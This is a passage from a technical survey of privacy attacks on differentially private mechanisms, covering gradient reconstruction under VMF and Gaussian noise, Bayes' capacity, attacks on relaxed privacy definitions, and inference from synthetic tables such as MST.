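| Fashion-MNIST | 0.49 | 2.50 | 2.95 | 74.89% | 44.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 112 | 1.86 | 2.90 | 82.04% | 60.03% |

At every ε, the attack was less successful against VMF noise than against Gaussian noise, but the classifier was more accurate with Gaussian noise. Without privacy protection, the classifier's accuracy was 93.99% on MNIST and 84.71% on Fashion-MNIST.

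Across the two mechanisms, a smaller ε also did not always give a larger reconstruction error. On MNIST, VMF noise at ε = 112 gave a larger error than Gaussian noise at ε = 0.49. Raising ε from 0.49 to 112 reduced the Gaussian error by about a quarter but barely changed the VMF error. At ε = 173, some of the images reconstructed from gradients with Gaussian noise were recognisable, while those from gradients with VMF noise were barely recognisable.

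The attack was not very strong even without noise. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, averaged only 0.23 on both datasets. Clipping the gradients without adding noise nearly doubled the mean squared error on MNIST, from 1.37 to 2.64, but structural similarity rose slightly, to 0.26, so the two measures of success can give conflicting results. Gaussian noise at ε = 173 gave an error of 2.82, only slightly more than clipping alone.

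### Why equal epsilons meant unequal noise

The result may be due to the conversion overstating the epsilon of VMF noise, since each step gives an upper bound. The VMF runs would then have had more noise than the stated guarantee required. Their low accuracy fits this explanation, because extra noise would hinder both the attacker and the training.

However, the comparison counts training steps differently for VMF and Gaussian noise, which has the opposite effect. The sampling rate in the conversion is 128/60,000, the chance that a record is in one batch. Three epochs contain about 1,400 batches, but the formula for VMF noise counts only three runs of the mechanism, one per epoch. Most of the published VMF values, including ε = 112 at κ = 400, are consistent with three runs, while the Gaussian values are consistent with counting all 1,400 batches.

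Counting every batch for VMF noise too would raise its ε at κ = 75 from 0.49 to roughly 1.5. To match the Gaussian run at ε = 0.49, κ would have to fall to about 48. The VMF mechanism would then add even more noise, so the attack would probably do no better and the classifier would be less accurate. The miscount therefore doesn't explain why VMF noise protected the images better.

The main reason is probably the order of operations in the training algorithm. Both versions clip the gradients of the 128 images and average them. The Gaussian version adds noise to this average, and because one image can change the average by only a small amount, the algorithm divides the noise by 128. The VMF version first rescales the average to length 1. If the gradients of the other 127 images cancel out, the remaining image alone determines the direction, and replacing it could reverse that direction. The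 noise has to protect against this case, however unlikely.

On ordinary data, far more of the gradient survives Gaussian noise than VMF noise. At ε = 0.49, the Gaussian noise vector has a length of about 1.1. If the averaged gradient has a length of 1, Gaussian noise turns it by about 48°, while VMF noise typically turns it by about 90°. At ε = 173, the angles are about 9° for Gaussian noise and 88° for VMF noise. The gap is smaller when the averaged gradient is shorter, but even at a length of 0.1 and ε = 0.49, the cosine between the noisy and original gradients is about 0.09 for Gaussian noise and 0.0055 for VMF noise. The classifier still learns something from VMF gradients because their small average tilt in the right direction adds up over many steps.

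Metric privacy describes this situation better than a single (ε, δ) guarantee, which describes only the worst case, where replacing one image reverses the averaged gradient. If the replacement turns the gradient by 10° instead, the distance between the two inputs is 0.17 rather than 2. At κ = 75, the evidence available to an attacker trying to detect the replacement then falls from μ = 1.28 to about 0.11.

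The experiment supports the claim that mechanisms with equal epsilons can have very different reconstruction risks. It gives much weaker support for a special advantage of directional noise against reconstruction, because VMF noise may have protected the images simply by destroying much more of the gradient than Gaussian noise did.

### Comparisons at equal accuracy

Biswas and colleagues say that VMF noise still protects better than Gaussian noise when both mechanisms reach the same accuracy. This would answer the objection that VMF only adds more noise, since that advantage should disappear at equal accuracy. But their published results contain few pairs of runs that allow this comparison. With batches of 128, the least accurate Gaussian run in their tables was still more accurate than the most accurate VMF run on both datasets.

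The closest pairs come from their additional tests with batches of 16:

| Dataset | Noise | Accuracy | Mean squared error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VMF, κ = 400 | 66.9% | 4.04 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | Gaussian, σ = 1.23 | 68.5% | 3.85 | 0.089 |
| Fashion-MNIST | VMF, κ = 400 | 56.1% | 2.76 | 0.011 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian, σ = 1.23 | 57.2% | 2.80 | 0.013 |

On MNIST, VMF noise protected better as measured by both reconstruction error and structural similarity, but accuracy was slightly lower. On Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian noise gave larger reconstruction error and higher accuracy, while VMF noise gave marginally lower structural similarity. Since VMF noise did better on both measures only on MNIST, these results are weak evidence that it protects better in general.

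Faustini and colleagues found a clearer advantage for VMF noise in their earlier study. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, VMF noise at a nominal ε of 1 gave 50.7% accuracy, compared with 48.9% for Gaussian noise at a nominal ε of 50 and 52.2% without noise. The Inverting Gradients attack also had a larger error against the VMF version. For the same network on Fashion-MNIST, neither mechanism was clearly better.

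The two studies applied the noise at different points. Faustini and colleagues added VMF noise to each image's gradient before averaging, which cancelled out much of the noise. They also sometimes split a gradient into pieces and randomised each piece independently, which increases the privacy loss. They compared the mechanisms by attack success and accuracy, without converting the two epsilons to a common scale. Raising the nominal ε for VMF noise from 1 to 500 increased accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point, so the nominal value is a poor guide to how much the noise affected training.

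Both studies also depend heavily on one reconstruction attack, which was not designed for gradients with either kind of noise. Its scoring rule still suits VMF noise, because the candidate gradient with the highest cosine similarity to the output is also the most probable source. But the attack does not use the detailed knowledge of images that made the diffusion-based attack in the previous section so effective, and a server could also combine evidence from many rounds of training.

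Biswas and colleagues tried Deep Leakage from Gradients too, and VMF noise had no advantage. At ε = 173, the errors on MNIST were 0.293 for Gaussian noise and 0.290 for VMF noise, and those on Fashion-MNIST were almost identical. This attack failed against both mechanisms even at the lowest noise level, so it cannot show which would protect better against a more capable attacker.

### Bayes' capacity

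Biswas and colleagues propose Bayes' capacity as an alternative to ε. It is the largest factor by which a mechanism's output can multiply any attacker's expected gain. The measure comes from quantitative information flow, which studies how much a system reveals about its secret inputs. Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi (2022) illustrate it in *Explaining ǫ in local differential privacy* with a survey question whose possible answers are yes, maybe and no.

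They compare two mechanisms, G and R. Each row of the table shows the probability of each report for one true answer.

| True answer | G: yes | G: maybe | G: no | R: yes | R: maybe | R: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Maybe | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| No | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

R is generalised randomised response. Epsilon is the natural log of the largest ratio within a column. That ratio is 4 for G and 3 for R, so ε is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for G and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for R, which makes R look safer.

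To calculate Bayes' capacity, take the largest probability in each column and add them up:

G: 2/3 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 5/3 ≈ 1.67

R: 3/5 + 3/5 + 3/5 = 9/5 = 1.80.

By this measure, G is safer. Without a report, an attacker who considers the three answers equally likely guesses right a third of the time. A report from G raises his success rate to 56%, a factor of 5/3, and a report from R raises it to 60%, a factor of 9/5.

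The same number limits attackers with other priors and aims. Suppose the attacker sees a report y and takes an action w, which earns him a gain g(w, x) if the true answer is x. The gain must not be negative, but otherwise it can represent almost any goal, such as guessing right within two tries or coming close to the true value. If π(x) is his prior, his expected gain is

the sum over y of the maximum over w of Σ_x π(x) · Pr(y | x) · g(w, x).

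Now replace each Pr(y | x) with m(y), the largest probability in column y. This cannot reduce the total. Since m(y) does not depend on the true answer, it can move outside the inner sum, which leaves

[the sum over y of m(y)] × [the maximum over w of Σ_x π(x) · g(w, x)].

The first factor is Bayes' capacity, and the second is the attacker's expected gain without a report. A report can therefore multiply any attacker's expected gain by at most the capacity. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) calls this result the "miracle" theorem because such a simple calculation covers every gain function.

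Fernandes and colleagues prove that epsilon has a similar interpretation, with e^ε as the tightest limit on the factor by which the most revealing report, however rare, can increase an attacker's expected gain. Bayes' capacity averages over all reports. They describe the average as the perspective of a data curator protecting a whole dataset, and the worst case as that of a person worried about her own record. They still call R generally safer, since it can increase no attacker's gain by more than a factor of 3, compared with 4 for G, but they judge G safer against attackers who care only about the average.

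A measure of average leakage can miss rare but severe leaks. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) shows that average leakage can approach zero while ε grows without limit. For example, a mechanism might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of publishing a secret that has a thousand possible values, and otherwise publish nothing. Its capacity is about 1.01, close to the minimum of 1, but it doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε.

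### Capacity as a predictor of reconstruction

For continuous outputs, Bayes' capacity replaces the sum of column maxima with an integral. Biswas and colleagues show that, for the attack on gradients, the capacity depends only on the step that adds noise, because the earlier calculations are deterministic. They derived capacity formulas for Gaussian and directional noise and compared them with the measured reconstruction errors. For either kind of noise, the error was larger when the capacity was smaller, whereas the same ε gave different errors for the two kinds. They conclude that capacity predicts reconstruction risk better than ε does.

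Their printed formulas don't fully support this finding. For VMF noise, the capacity is about e^75 at κ = 75 and e^394 at κ = 400. For Gaussian noise with σ = 1.23, it is about e^95 if the algorithm clips the whole gradient to length 1, or e^284 if it clips each of the three layers separately. Either figure makes this Gaussian noise look safer than VMF noise at κ = 400. Yet the attack on MNIST reconstructed the images more accurately under the Gaussian noise, with an error of 3.92 compared with 4.34.

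The formula omits the division of the Gaussian noise by the batch size. Including this division raises the capacity at σ = 1.23 to about e^9,900, well above that of any VMF setting, and the order by capacity then agrees with the measured errors. But this agreement is only weak evidence that capacity is a good way to compare mechanisms. With batches of 128, every VMF setting had a larger error than every Gaussian one, so any measure that rates VMF noise as safer would also agree. Within each mechanism, ε also orders the settings correctly.

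The absolute values are not informative here either. A capacity of e^75 would let an attacker multiply his chance of success by about 10³². This limit is meaningful for an attacker guessing an exact direction among countless possibilities, but not for one with ten candidate images, whose chance can grow at most tenfold. Hayes and colleagues' bound is far more useful in the second case because it takes the number of candidates into account.

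Ranking mechanisms by capacity can also give the wrong order for a particular attack. In the three-answer survey, G has lower capacity than R but protects less against an attacker who already knows that the answer is not "maybe" and considers yes and no equally likely. He guesses right 75% of the time with a report from G and 70% of the time with one from R.

Biswas and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that a lower capacity need not mean a larger mean squared error, although they observed that pattern in their experiments. Their model also assumes that the attacker wants the exact input and considers all feasible inputs equally likely. Real attackers usually want an image that is close enough, and some images are much more plausible than others.

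### Refinement orders

A stronger way to compare two mechanisms is to check whether one is at least as safe as the other for every prior and every gain function. If it is, it is a refinement of the other. Refinement extends Blackwell dominance from two possible secrets to any number, and Gonze and colleagues use trade-off functions to check for it when there are only two. *The Laplace Mechanism has optimal utility for differential privacy over continuous queries* (2021) explains that, with any number of secrets, refinement still means that processing the less safe mechanism's output can reproduce the safer one's.

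*Refinement orders for quantitative information flow and differential privacy*, by Chatzikokolakis, Fernandes and Palamidessi, contrasts the worst-case view of differential privacy with the average view of quantitative information flow. Refinement in the average sense also guarantees safety in the worst case, so the refined mechanism cannot have a larger ε or capacity than the original.

Mechanisms of different kinds rarely meet this standard, and G and R do not. An attacker who considers all three answers equally likely learns more from R, while one who has ruled out "maybe" learns more from G, so no processing of either report can imitate the other.

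Gaussian and VMF noise also fail the test. Two averaged gradients can point the same way but have lengths of 1 and 0.5. The VMF mechanism rescales both to length 1, so an attacker cannot tell from its output which one the participant had. Gaussian noise at σ = 1.23, divided by the batch size of 128, has a standard deviation of only about 0.01 per coordinate, so the attacker can tell the two gradients apart almost perfectly.

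Two gradients of length 0.001 that point in opposite directions differ by only about a fifth of the Gaussian noise's standard deviation, so the attacker can barely distinguish them. The VMF mechanism rescales them to length 1 before adding noise. At κ = 75 they then differ by 1.28 standard deviations, so the attacker learns more under VMF noise than under Gaussian noise.

Biswas and colleagues consider refinement the more reliable comparison but too demanding for most settings. Where it does not hold, they recommend choosing a measure that matches the attack of concern. For reconstruction from gradients, they advise using both Bayes' capacity and ε, because neither covers every attack on its own.

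## Relaxed definitions under which a small epsilon permits reconstruction

A data holder can report an ε below 0.001 while an attacker recovers every value in the dataset, if the ε comes from a relaxed definition that compares fewer pairs of datasets than differential privacy does. *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (Protivash, Durrell and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this for two such definitions, individual differential privacy and bootstrap differential privacy.

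### Fewer neighbouring datasets, less noise

Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs that look nothing like the real data. *Individual Differential Privacy* (Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2016) considers this stricter than necessary. The data holder knows the actual dataset, D, and a person deciding whether to take part only needs to know that her record will hardly affect results computed from D. Individual differential privacy therefore requires similar output distributions only between D and each dataset that differs from it in one record.

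Individual differential privacy can require much less noise than differential privacy. The Laplace mechanism adds noise with a scale of sensitivity divided by ε, where sensitivity is the largest change that one record can make to the published statistic. Differential privacy uses the global sensitivity, which is the largest change across all pairs of neighbouring datasets, whereas individual differential privacy uses the local sensitivity, which is the largest change between the actual dataset D and any of its neighbours.

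Suppose a data holder publishes a median income, and incomes can range from €0 to €1 million. If about half the people earned nothing and the rest earned €1 million, changing one record could move the median across the whole range, so differential privacy with ε = 1 requires noise with a scale of €1 million. But if the three middle incomes in the actual data are €30,000, €30,100 and €30,300, changing one record can move the median by at most €200, so individual differential privacy with ε = 1 requires a scale of only €200.

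Smooth sensitivity is one of the better methods for medians under ordinary differential privacy. It also considers the local sensitivities of other datasets, but it needs noise with heavier tails. Soria-Comas and colleagues compared the methods at ε = 1 with both sensitivities set to 1. Under individual differential privacy, 95% of the noise fell between −3 and 3. With smooth sensitivity, the range was ±34 or ±102, depending on the noise distribution. Individual differential privacy offers no gain for simple counts, because one record can change a count by 1 whatever the data are.

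O'Keefe and Charest (2019), in *Bootstrap Differential Privacy*, similarly worried that differential privacy's guarantees could be so strong that published results would be of little use. They applied their relaxation to the tables that statistical agencies publish. Under bootstrap differential privacy, neighbouring datasets still differ in one record, but they may contain only records that occur in the actual data, each any number of times. For a table of total incomes, the noise then has to cover only the gap between the highest and lowest incomes in the data, rather than the gap between the highest and lowest possible incomes.

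Both definitions keep differential privacy's rules for later processing and repeated releases, so a data holder can track a privacy budget in the usual way.

### How the amount of noise reveals the data

Soria-Comas and colleagues illustrate their definition with the medians of two small datasets. The median of {0, 0, 0, 0, 1} is 0 and stays 0 whichever record changes, so the local sensitivity is zero and the data holder publishes the exact median. The median of {0, 0, 0, 1, 1} is also 0, but changing one record could make it 1, so the data holder adds noise.

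These two datasets differ only in the fifth person's record. An attacker who knows the other four records (0, 0, 0 and 1) can tell which dataset is real by checking whether the published median is exactly 0. If the median is noisy, the fifth person's value is 1. The attacker learns this with near certainty at any ε.

The definition misses this leak because it considers one mechanism at a time. For {0, 0, 0, 0, 1}, the data holder chooses a mechanism without noise, and this mechanism would give the same output for the other dataset. But if the other dataset were the real one, the data holder would have chosen a different mechanism. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith warned in 2007 that the size of the noise can reveal information in this way.

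Protivash and colleagues turned the leak into an attack that works on nearly any dataset. Their attacker asks whether more than b people have a value in a certain range, and the true answer is 1 for yes or 0 for no. In one of their examples, six people have incomes of 5, 8, 15, 16, 17 and 18, so two incomes lie between 1 and 10. The data holder's response depends on b:

| Question about incomes between 1 and 10 | True answer | Could one changed record reverse it? | Response |
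|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0 people? | 1 | No | Exactly 1 |
| More than 1 person? | 1 | Yes | 1 plus noise |
| More than 2 people? | 0 | Yes | 0 plus noise |
| More than 3 people? | 0 | No | Exactly 0 |

The attacker first asks whether there are more than three people. He gets an exact 0, so there are at most two, because with three the answer would have been noisy. He then asks whether there are more than two. This answer is noisy, so the count must be two or three, and since the first answer ruled out three, it is exactly two.

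The second response reveals more than an honest "no" would have, since "no" would only have ruled out counts above two. The attacker repeats the procedure on smaller and smaller ranges to find every income. He then moves to the next column, for example by asking about the heights of all the 18-year-olds, and continues until he has the whole table.

### Why dividing the budget does not help

Each query in this attack uses an ε of only 10⁻¹⁰. Under ordinary differential privacy, the data holder could add noise to the count before comparing it with b. At such a small ε, the two possible answers would be almost equally likely.

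Under individual differential privacy, a smaller ε leaves exact answers exact and adds more noise to the others, which makes them easier to recognise. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰ the noise has a scale of ten billion, and a typical response in the example is 9,450,462,192.89. The attacker only needs to notice whether an answer is noisy, so he can divide any privacy budget among as many queries as he likes without learning less from each one.

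Protivash and colleagues tested the attack on a banking dataset with 17 attributes for each of 45,211 people. They compared the number of queries the attack needed under individual differential privacy with the number it needed when the data holder gave true answers to the same kind of question.

| Attacker's goal | Queries with individual DP | Queries with true answers | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
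| Learn whether a person is in the data | 2 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Find one person's bank balance | 29.9 on average | 29.9 on average | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Find the rest of one person's record | 131.2 on average | 131.2 on average | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Recover the whole dataset | 5,418,936 | 5,200,591 | 0.00054 |

The attack recovered all 768,587 values. It needed only 4% more queries under individual differential privacy than with true answers. The table shows averages for 1,815 people whom the attacker could single out by age, marital status, education, job type and housing loan.

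Under ordinary differential privacy with the same ε, the attacker would have learned almost nothing. If he thought a person equally likely to have either value of a yes/no attribute, he could guess right at most 50.01% of the time. A property called group privacy protects against recovery of the whole dataset. Since differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, the bounds multiply along a chain of them, so changing k records can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^(kε). For all 45,211 records, this factor is about 44 billion, which is negligible compared with the 2^45,211 datasets that remain possible even if the attacker is missing only one yes/no attribute per person.

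Individual differential privacy has no such chain because the mechanism changes with the dataset. Soria-Comas and colleagues acknowledged the loss of group privacy in their original paper but considered it acceptable, since a release is usually meant to provide statistics about groups. The attack shows that group privacy also protects individuals, because an attacker can combine many answers about groups to isolate one person.

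The attacker can exploit bootstrap differential privacy by asking whether any record fits a description. The response is exactly 0 if none does, and noisy if some do and some don't. This lets him find out which records occur in the data, but not how many copies of each there are. O'Keefe and Charest had already noted that their definition allows this information to leak. Protivash and colleagues showed that the recommended Laplace mechanism does leak it, though they didn't run an experiment. In a detailed dataset where few people have identical records, a list of the distinct records is nearly the whole dataset.

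### Attempts to repair the definitions

One obvious repair is to make every answer noisy, for instance by adding 1 to the local sensitivity before setting the noise. The scale is then either 1/ε or 2/ε. The attacker can ask the same question m times, using ε/m of the privacy budget each time, and infer from the spread of the responses which scale the data holder used. In two million simulations, this test was right 80.3% of the time with 10 repetitions, 98.8% with 100 and every time with 1,000. Its accuracy does not depend on ε. The repair makes the attack slower, but the attack requires no additional budget.

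Rounding each response to 0 or 1 also fails. When the attacker repeats a question, an exact answer stays the same, while a very noisy one keeps switching between 0 and 1. Protivash and colleagues suggest 15 repetitions and put the chance of a mistake below one in ten billion. The correct figure is about one in 16,000, but 35 repetitions would bring it below one in ten billion within the same budget.

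In the journal version, Protivash, Durrell and colleagues (2024) discuss other countermeasures:

- Adding noise to the count before comparing it with the threshold stops the attack, but this is ordinary differential privacy.
- Banning such questions restricts legitimate research and leaves open whether other questions would work as well.
- A limit on the number of queries would stop full reconstruction, but an attacker needs only two to learn whether someone is in the data.
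- A minimum ε per query would also limit their number, but analysts would then have to use queries that leak at least that much. Even with a minimum of 0.01, the two-query attack would cost only 0.02.

They also show that the problem lies in the definitions themselves. Suppose a data holder looks at D and chooses a mechanism that prints D whatever its input is. This mechanism gives the same output for D and all its neighbours, so it satisfies individual differential privacy with ε = 0. In general, the data holder can publish any information he used to choose the mechanism, at any ε. If he may not use any information about the data, the definition becomes ordinary differential privacy. Sometimes the information is fairly harmless, such as the exact state populations that the 2020 US census treated as public. Under individual differential privacy, however, the information that determines which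 datasets to protect identifies D completely.

The attack assumes that the data holder answers questions the attacker chooses, and a full reconstruction takes millions of answers. But many agencies publish a dataset once and answer no questions. Soria-Comas, Sánchez and colleagues (2023), in *Conciliating Privacy and Utility in Data Releases*, use individual differential privacy for this kind of release. They group similar values, replace each with the group's average, and then add noise. They argue that the result cannot protect people less than grouping alone. The attack above does not apply directly to such a release.

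They also claim that individual differential privacy protects people as well as differential privacy does, but the example with five records contradicts this. They contrast the small epsilons their method allows with the epsilon of 39.9 that the Census Bureau used in 2020, but the two epsilons limit different things, so the smaller one is not evidence of better protection.

Some relaxations avoid this weakness. Protivash and colleagues note that (ε, δ)-DP, Rényi differential privacy and guarantees based on trade-off functions all retain some form of group privacy, which prevents reconstruction.

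### What has to match before two epsilons are comparable

Epsilon limits a ratio of probabilities over a chosen set of dataset pairs. Removing pairs from the set can lower a mechanism's ε without changing the mechanism. In the income example, noise with a fixed scale of €200 has ε = 1 under individual differential privacy and ε = 5,000 under differential privacy. If the scale varies with the data, the mechanism may have no finite ε under differential privacy. Two epsilons are comparable only if they use the same neighbouring relation, the rule for which datasets count as neighbours. The same caution applies to metric privacy.

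Within ordinary differential privacy, the right relation depends on what the data holder wants to hide. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out in *Beyond Membership* (2025) that most software for private training calculates ε for adding or removing a record. This ε limits how well an attacker can detect whether someone took part. Hiding an attribute of a person whose participation is already known requires a guarantee for replacing one record with another.

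To test the difference, the researchers used DP-SGD to train the last layer of an image classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. In each run, they inserted one of two artificial gradients that pointed in opposite directions, and an attacker had to use the trained model to work out which one they had inserted. The attacker's error rates implied an ε above the add-or-remove limit but consistent with the limit for replacement. Attacks that could change only a training record were weaker. The ε they implied sometimes exceeded the add-or-remove limit too, but not when the researchers trained a network from scratch on the Purchase100 dataset.

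Converting an add-or-remove guarantee to a replacement guarantee can raise δ as well as ε. By the general rule, (2, 10⁻⁵) becomes (4, 8.4 × 10⁻⁵), although calculations for a specific mechanism can give lower values. The reverse conversion is not possible in general, as *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (2025) explains, because replacement does not protect the size of the dataset. For example, a mechanism that publishes the exact number of records has ε = 0 under replacement but no finite ε under add-or-remove.

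The protected unit has to match too. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) distinguishes example-level privacy, which protects a single data entry, from user-level privacy, which protects everything one person contributed. NIST's glossary entry *event‐level privacy* gives a single transaction as an example of a narrow unit.

Suppose a hospital's dataset has one record per visit, and a mechanism satisfies ε = 0.1 for each record. One patient has visited 50 times. Removing one of her records can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^0.1, so removing all 50 can change it by a factor of up to e^5, about 148. Her person-level bound is therefore ε = 5.

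| | One visit, ε = 0.1 | All 50 visits, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy when membership is a coin toss | 52.5% | 99.3% |
| Highest probability after the output, from a prior of 1% | 1.1% | 60% |

The patient may care much more about whether an attacker can tell that she was ever treated there than about whether he can detect one particular visit. If the record-level guarantee also has a δ of 10⁻⁵, the general bound for 50 records raises δ to about 0.014.

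The actual person-level risk depends on what the hospital publishes. If it publishes the number of visits with Laplace noise of scale 10, her records change the count by 50, and her person-level ε is 5, the maximum the bound allows. If it publishes the number of different patients with the same noise, she changes the count by only 1, and her person-level ε is 0.1. Counting at most ten visits per patient would lower the person-level ε for the visit count to 1, which is a much stronger guarantee for this patient than a record-level ε of 0.1.

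## Synthetic tables, where reconstruction levels off as epsilon grows

A data holder who wants to share a whole dataset instead of a few counts can publish a synthetic table, which contains artificial records with many of the same statistical patterns as the real ones. In tests of six methods that generate such tables with differential privacy, attackers got better at inferring people's hidden attributes until ε reached about 10, but improved little as ε rose from there to about 1,000.

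### How MST generates a table

McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021), in *Winning the NIST Contest*, describe a common approach with three stages: choose summary statistics, add noise to them, and generate records that fit the noisy statistics. A version of their method won a 2018 competition organised by NIST. The general version, MST, works as follows:

1. Count how many people have each value in each column, and add Gaussian noise to the counts.
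2. Predict the counts for every pair of columns as if the columns were unrelated. The worse the prediction, the more strongly the two columns are related. Choose pairs at random, favouring the most strongly related, until they link all the columns. A table with 15 columns needs 14 pairs.
3. Count the combinations of values in each chosen pair, and add Gaussian noise.
4. Find the probability distribution that best fits all the noisy counts, and generate records from it.

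The second step uses a third of the privacy budget because the choice of pairs can reveal something about the data. The last step works only from noisy counts, so it uses none of the budget.

McKenna and colleagues give an example with 1,000 people from the 1940 US census and three columns: sex, labour force status and school attendance. They count people by sex and labour force status, then by labour force status and school attendance, and add noise with a standard deviation of 50 to the counts. The true number of women in the labour force is 23, the noisy count is −21, and the fitted distribution gives 0.

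The fitted distribution would miss some patterns even without noise. Among people recorded as outside the labour force, 45% of the men and 11% of the women attended school. Since the chosen pairs don't include sex and school, the model would give both sexes the overall rate of 17%. However large ε is, an attacker can't learn from this table that the men were about four times as likely as the women to attend school. *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* (2023) gives a similar example from more recent census data, in which MST at ε = 10 missed some of the constraints on children's records.

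### Fourteen attacks on thirteen methods

Golob and colleagues won NIST's 2025 Collaborative Research Cycle, a contest in which teams attacked synthetic and de-identified tables. Their 2026 study compares 14 attacks on 13 methods of protecting a table. Six use differential privacy, five generate synthetic records without it, and two edit the real records. The five datasets cover US census records from 1940 and 1994, housing, business owners and diabetes.

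The attacker sees the published table and knows a few facts about a real person in the original data. In the main tests on Adult, the 1994 census dataset, he knows her age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status, and has to infer nine other attributes, including her income bracket and occupation. Most of the attacks train a model on the published table to predict each hidden column from the known ones, then apply it to the target. CoBP-RA, the strongest attack on average, also uses relationships among the hidden columns to correct its predictions.

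The score gives more credit for inferring rare values. For each hidden column, it is equivalent to the attacker's accuracy on each possible value, averaged over those values. If 95% of people have one value and 5% have another, always guessing the common value scores 50% rather than 95%. The overall score is the average across hidden columns. The table shows some results for 10,000 Adult records, where always guessing the most common value scores about 10.5%.

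| Method | Random forest attack | CoBP-RA attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression (removes rare records, publishes the rest) | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| TabDDPM (diffusion model) | 38.9% | 40.4% |
| Synthpop (predicts columns one at a time) | 28.8% | 30.7% |
| Rank swapping (exchanges some values between records) | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| CTGAN (neural network) | 21.2% | 24.9% |
| MST, ε = 0.1 | 16.0% | 16.1% |
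| MST, ε = 1 | 22.1% | 23.5% |
| MST, ε = 10 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| MST, ε = 100 | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 25.4% | 26.1% |

The choice of method affected the score much more than the choice of attack did. The same random forest attack scored from 16% to 52%, while the three best attacks on any one table were within three points of each other. A low score doesn't imply a formal guarantee. CTGAN has none, yet its score was lower than MST's at ε = 10.

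Golob and colleagues tested all six differentially private methods at nine values of ε from 0.1 to 1,000. On the Adult dataset, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased the average score of three attacks by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the method. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by between −0.9 and +3.4 points. For three methods, this second change was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

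Much of the early rise for MST comes from one uninformative hidden column, education-num, which is a numerical code for the education level that the attacker already knows. Averaged over five attacks, its score rose from 22% at ε = 0.1 to 83% at ε = 1,000, which accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in the overall score. The other eight columns averaged 15.1% at ε = 0.1, 17.2% at ε = 1, and 17.6% at both ε = 10 and ε = 1,000, so MST's curve was nearly flat from ε = 1 for attributes the attacker didn't already know. The score for income was about 59% at every ε, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common bracket.

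On the diabetes data, a nearest-neighbour attack scored 42% to 44% against MST at every ε, about the same as guessing the most common values (42.5%). The same attack scored 84% against rank swapping and 76% against TabDDPM.

### Why reconstruction levels off

A larger ε reduces the noise in MST's counts but doesn't make it count more pairs of columns. For a table with 15 columns and δ = 10⁻⁹, McKenna and colleagues' formulas imply that the noise in each pair count has a standard deviation of about 420 people at ε = 0.1, 42 at ε = 1, 5 at ε = 10 and 0.2 at ε = 1,000. In a dataset of 10,000 people, an error of five hardly changes the counts of common combinations. Once the noise is that small, the attacker is limited mainly because MST never recorded some of the information.

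Attack success against optimal unary encoding levels off for a similar reason, since that survey mechanism drops half the true answers at every ε.

Golob and colleagues also tested whether making better use of the hidden columns would help the attacker. They had the attacker predict these columns one at a time, and supplied the true values of those already predicted. Even then, the attacker's score against MST at ε = 10 rose by at most 2.9 points, which suggests that the synthetic table held little further information for these attacks to use.

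The limit affects legitimate users too. In McKenna and colleagues' tests on 1940 census data, MST's overall error score fell from 0.12 at ε = 0.3 to 0.10 at ε = 1 and 0.09 at ε = 8. A data holder who raises ε far above 10 may therefore weaken the guarantee considerably for little gain in accuracy.

### Why membership inference can keep improving

*Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (Golob, Pentyala and colleagues, 2024) reports a different pattern for membership inference. The attacker has data on the wider population and knows which method generated the table. He runs that method 50 times on samples from the population to learn which statistics it tends to choose. He then checks whether the target's combinations of values are more common in the synthetic table than in the population. If they are, that suggests her record was in the original data.

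The researchers measured the attack's success by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. With 1,000 original records and ε = 10, the AUC was 0.61 against both MST and PrivateGSD, which evolves a table by trial and error until it fits the noisy statistics. According to the 2026 study, the attack on these two methods kept improving up to ε = 1,000.

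One person barely changes the patterns used for reconstruction, but a membership attack has to detect her effect on the counts. She adds 1 to one count in each of the 14 pair tables. By the formulas above, her combined effect on these tables is about 0.8 standard deviations of the noise at ε = 10 and about 22 at ε = 1,000. An attacker who knows everyone else's records and sees the noisy counts would find her membership hard to detect at ε = 10 and obvious at ε = 1,000, although the counts describe the population almost equally well at both values.

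Golob and colleagues offer a related explanation, which is that membership is a single bit, while reconstruction requires many attributes, and the number of possible combinations grows rapidly with each one. The missing statistics better explain the plateau they measured, because they scored each column separately, and the number of combinations would matter only if the attacker had to get the whole record right.

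The two attacks are also harder to compare than they appear because the attackers had different knowledge. The reconstruction attacker had no population data and did not use the details of the method. The 2026 study also ran simpler membership attacks, based on the distance to the nearest synthetic record, and their AUC against MST stayed at about 0.5 even at large ε. A reconstruction attacker with the knowledge used in the 2024 attack might do better than the published plateau, and Golob and colleagues acknowledge that knowing which statistics MST selected would allow stronger attacks.

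### Population patterns and unusual people

An attacker can infer a person's income from a synthetic table even if that person's record was not used to make it, because people with similar jobs and education tend to have similar incomes. Golob and colleagues tested for this by running the same attacks on people in the original data and on others from the same population. The original data had 1,000 records, and the attacker knew everything about each person except their income bracket.

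| Method | Score for people in the data | Score for people outside it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
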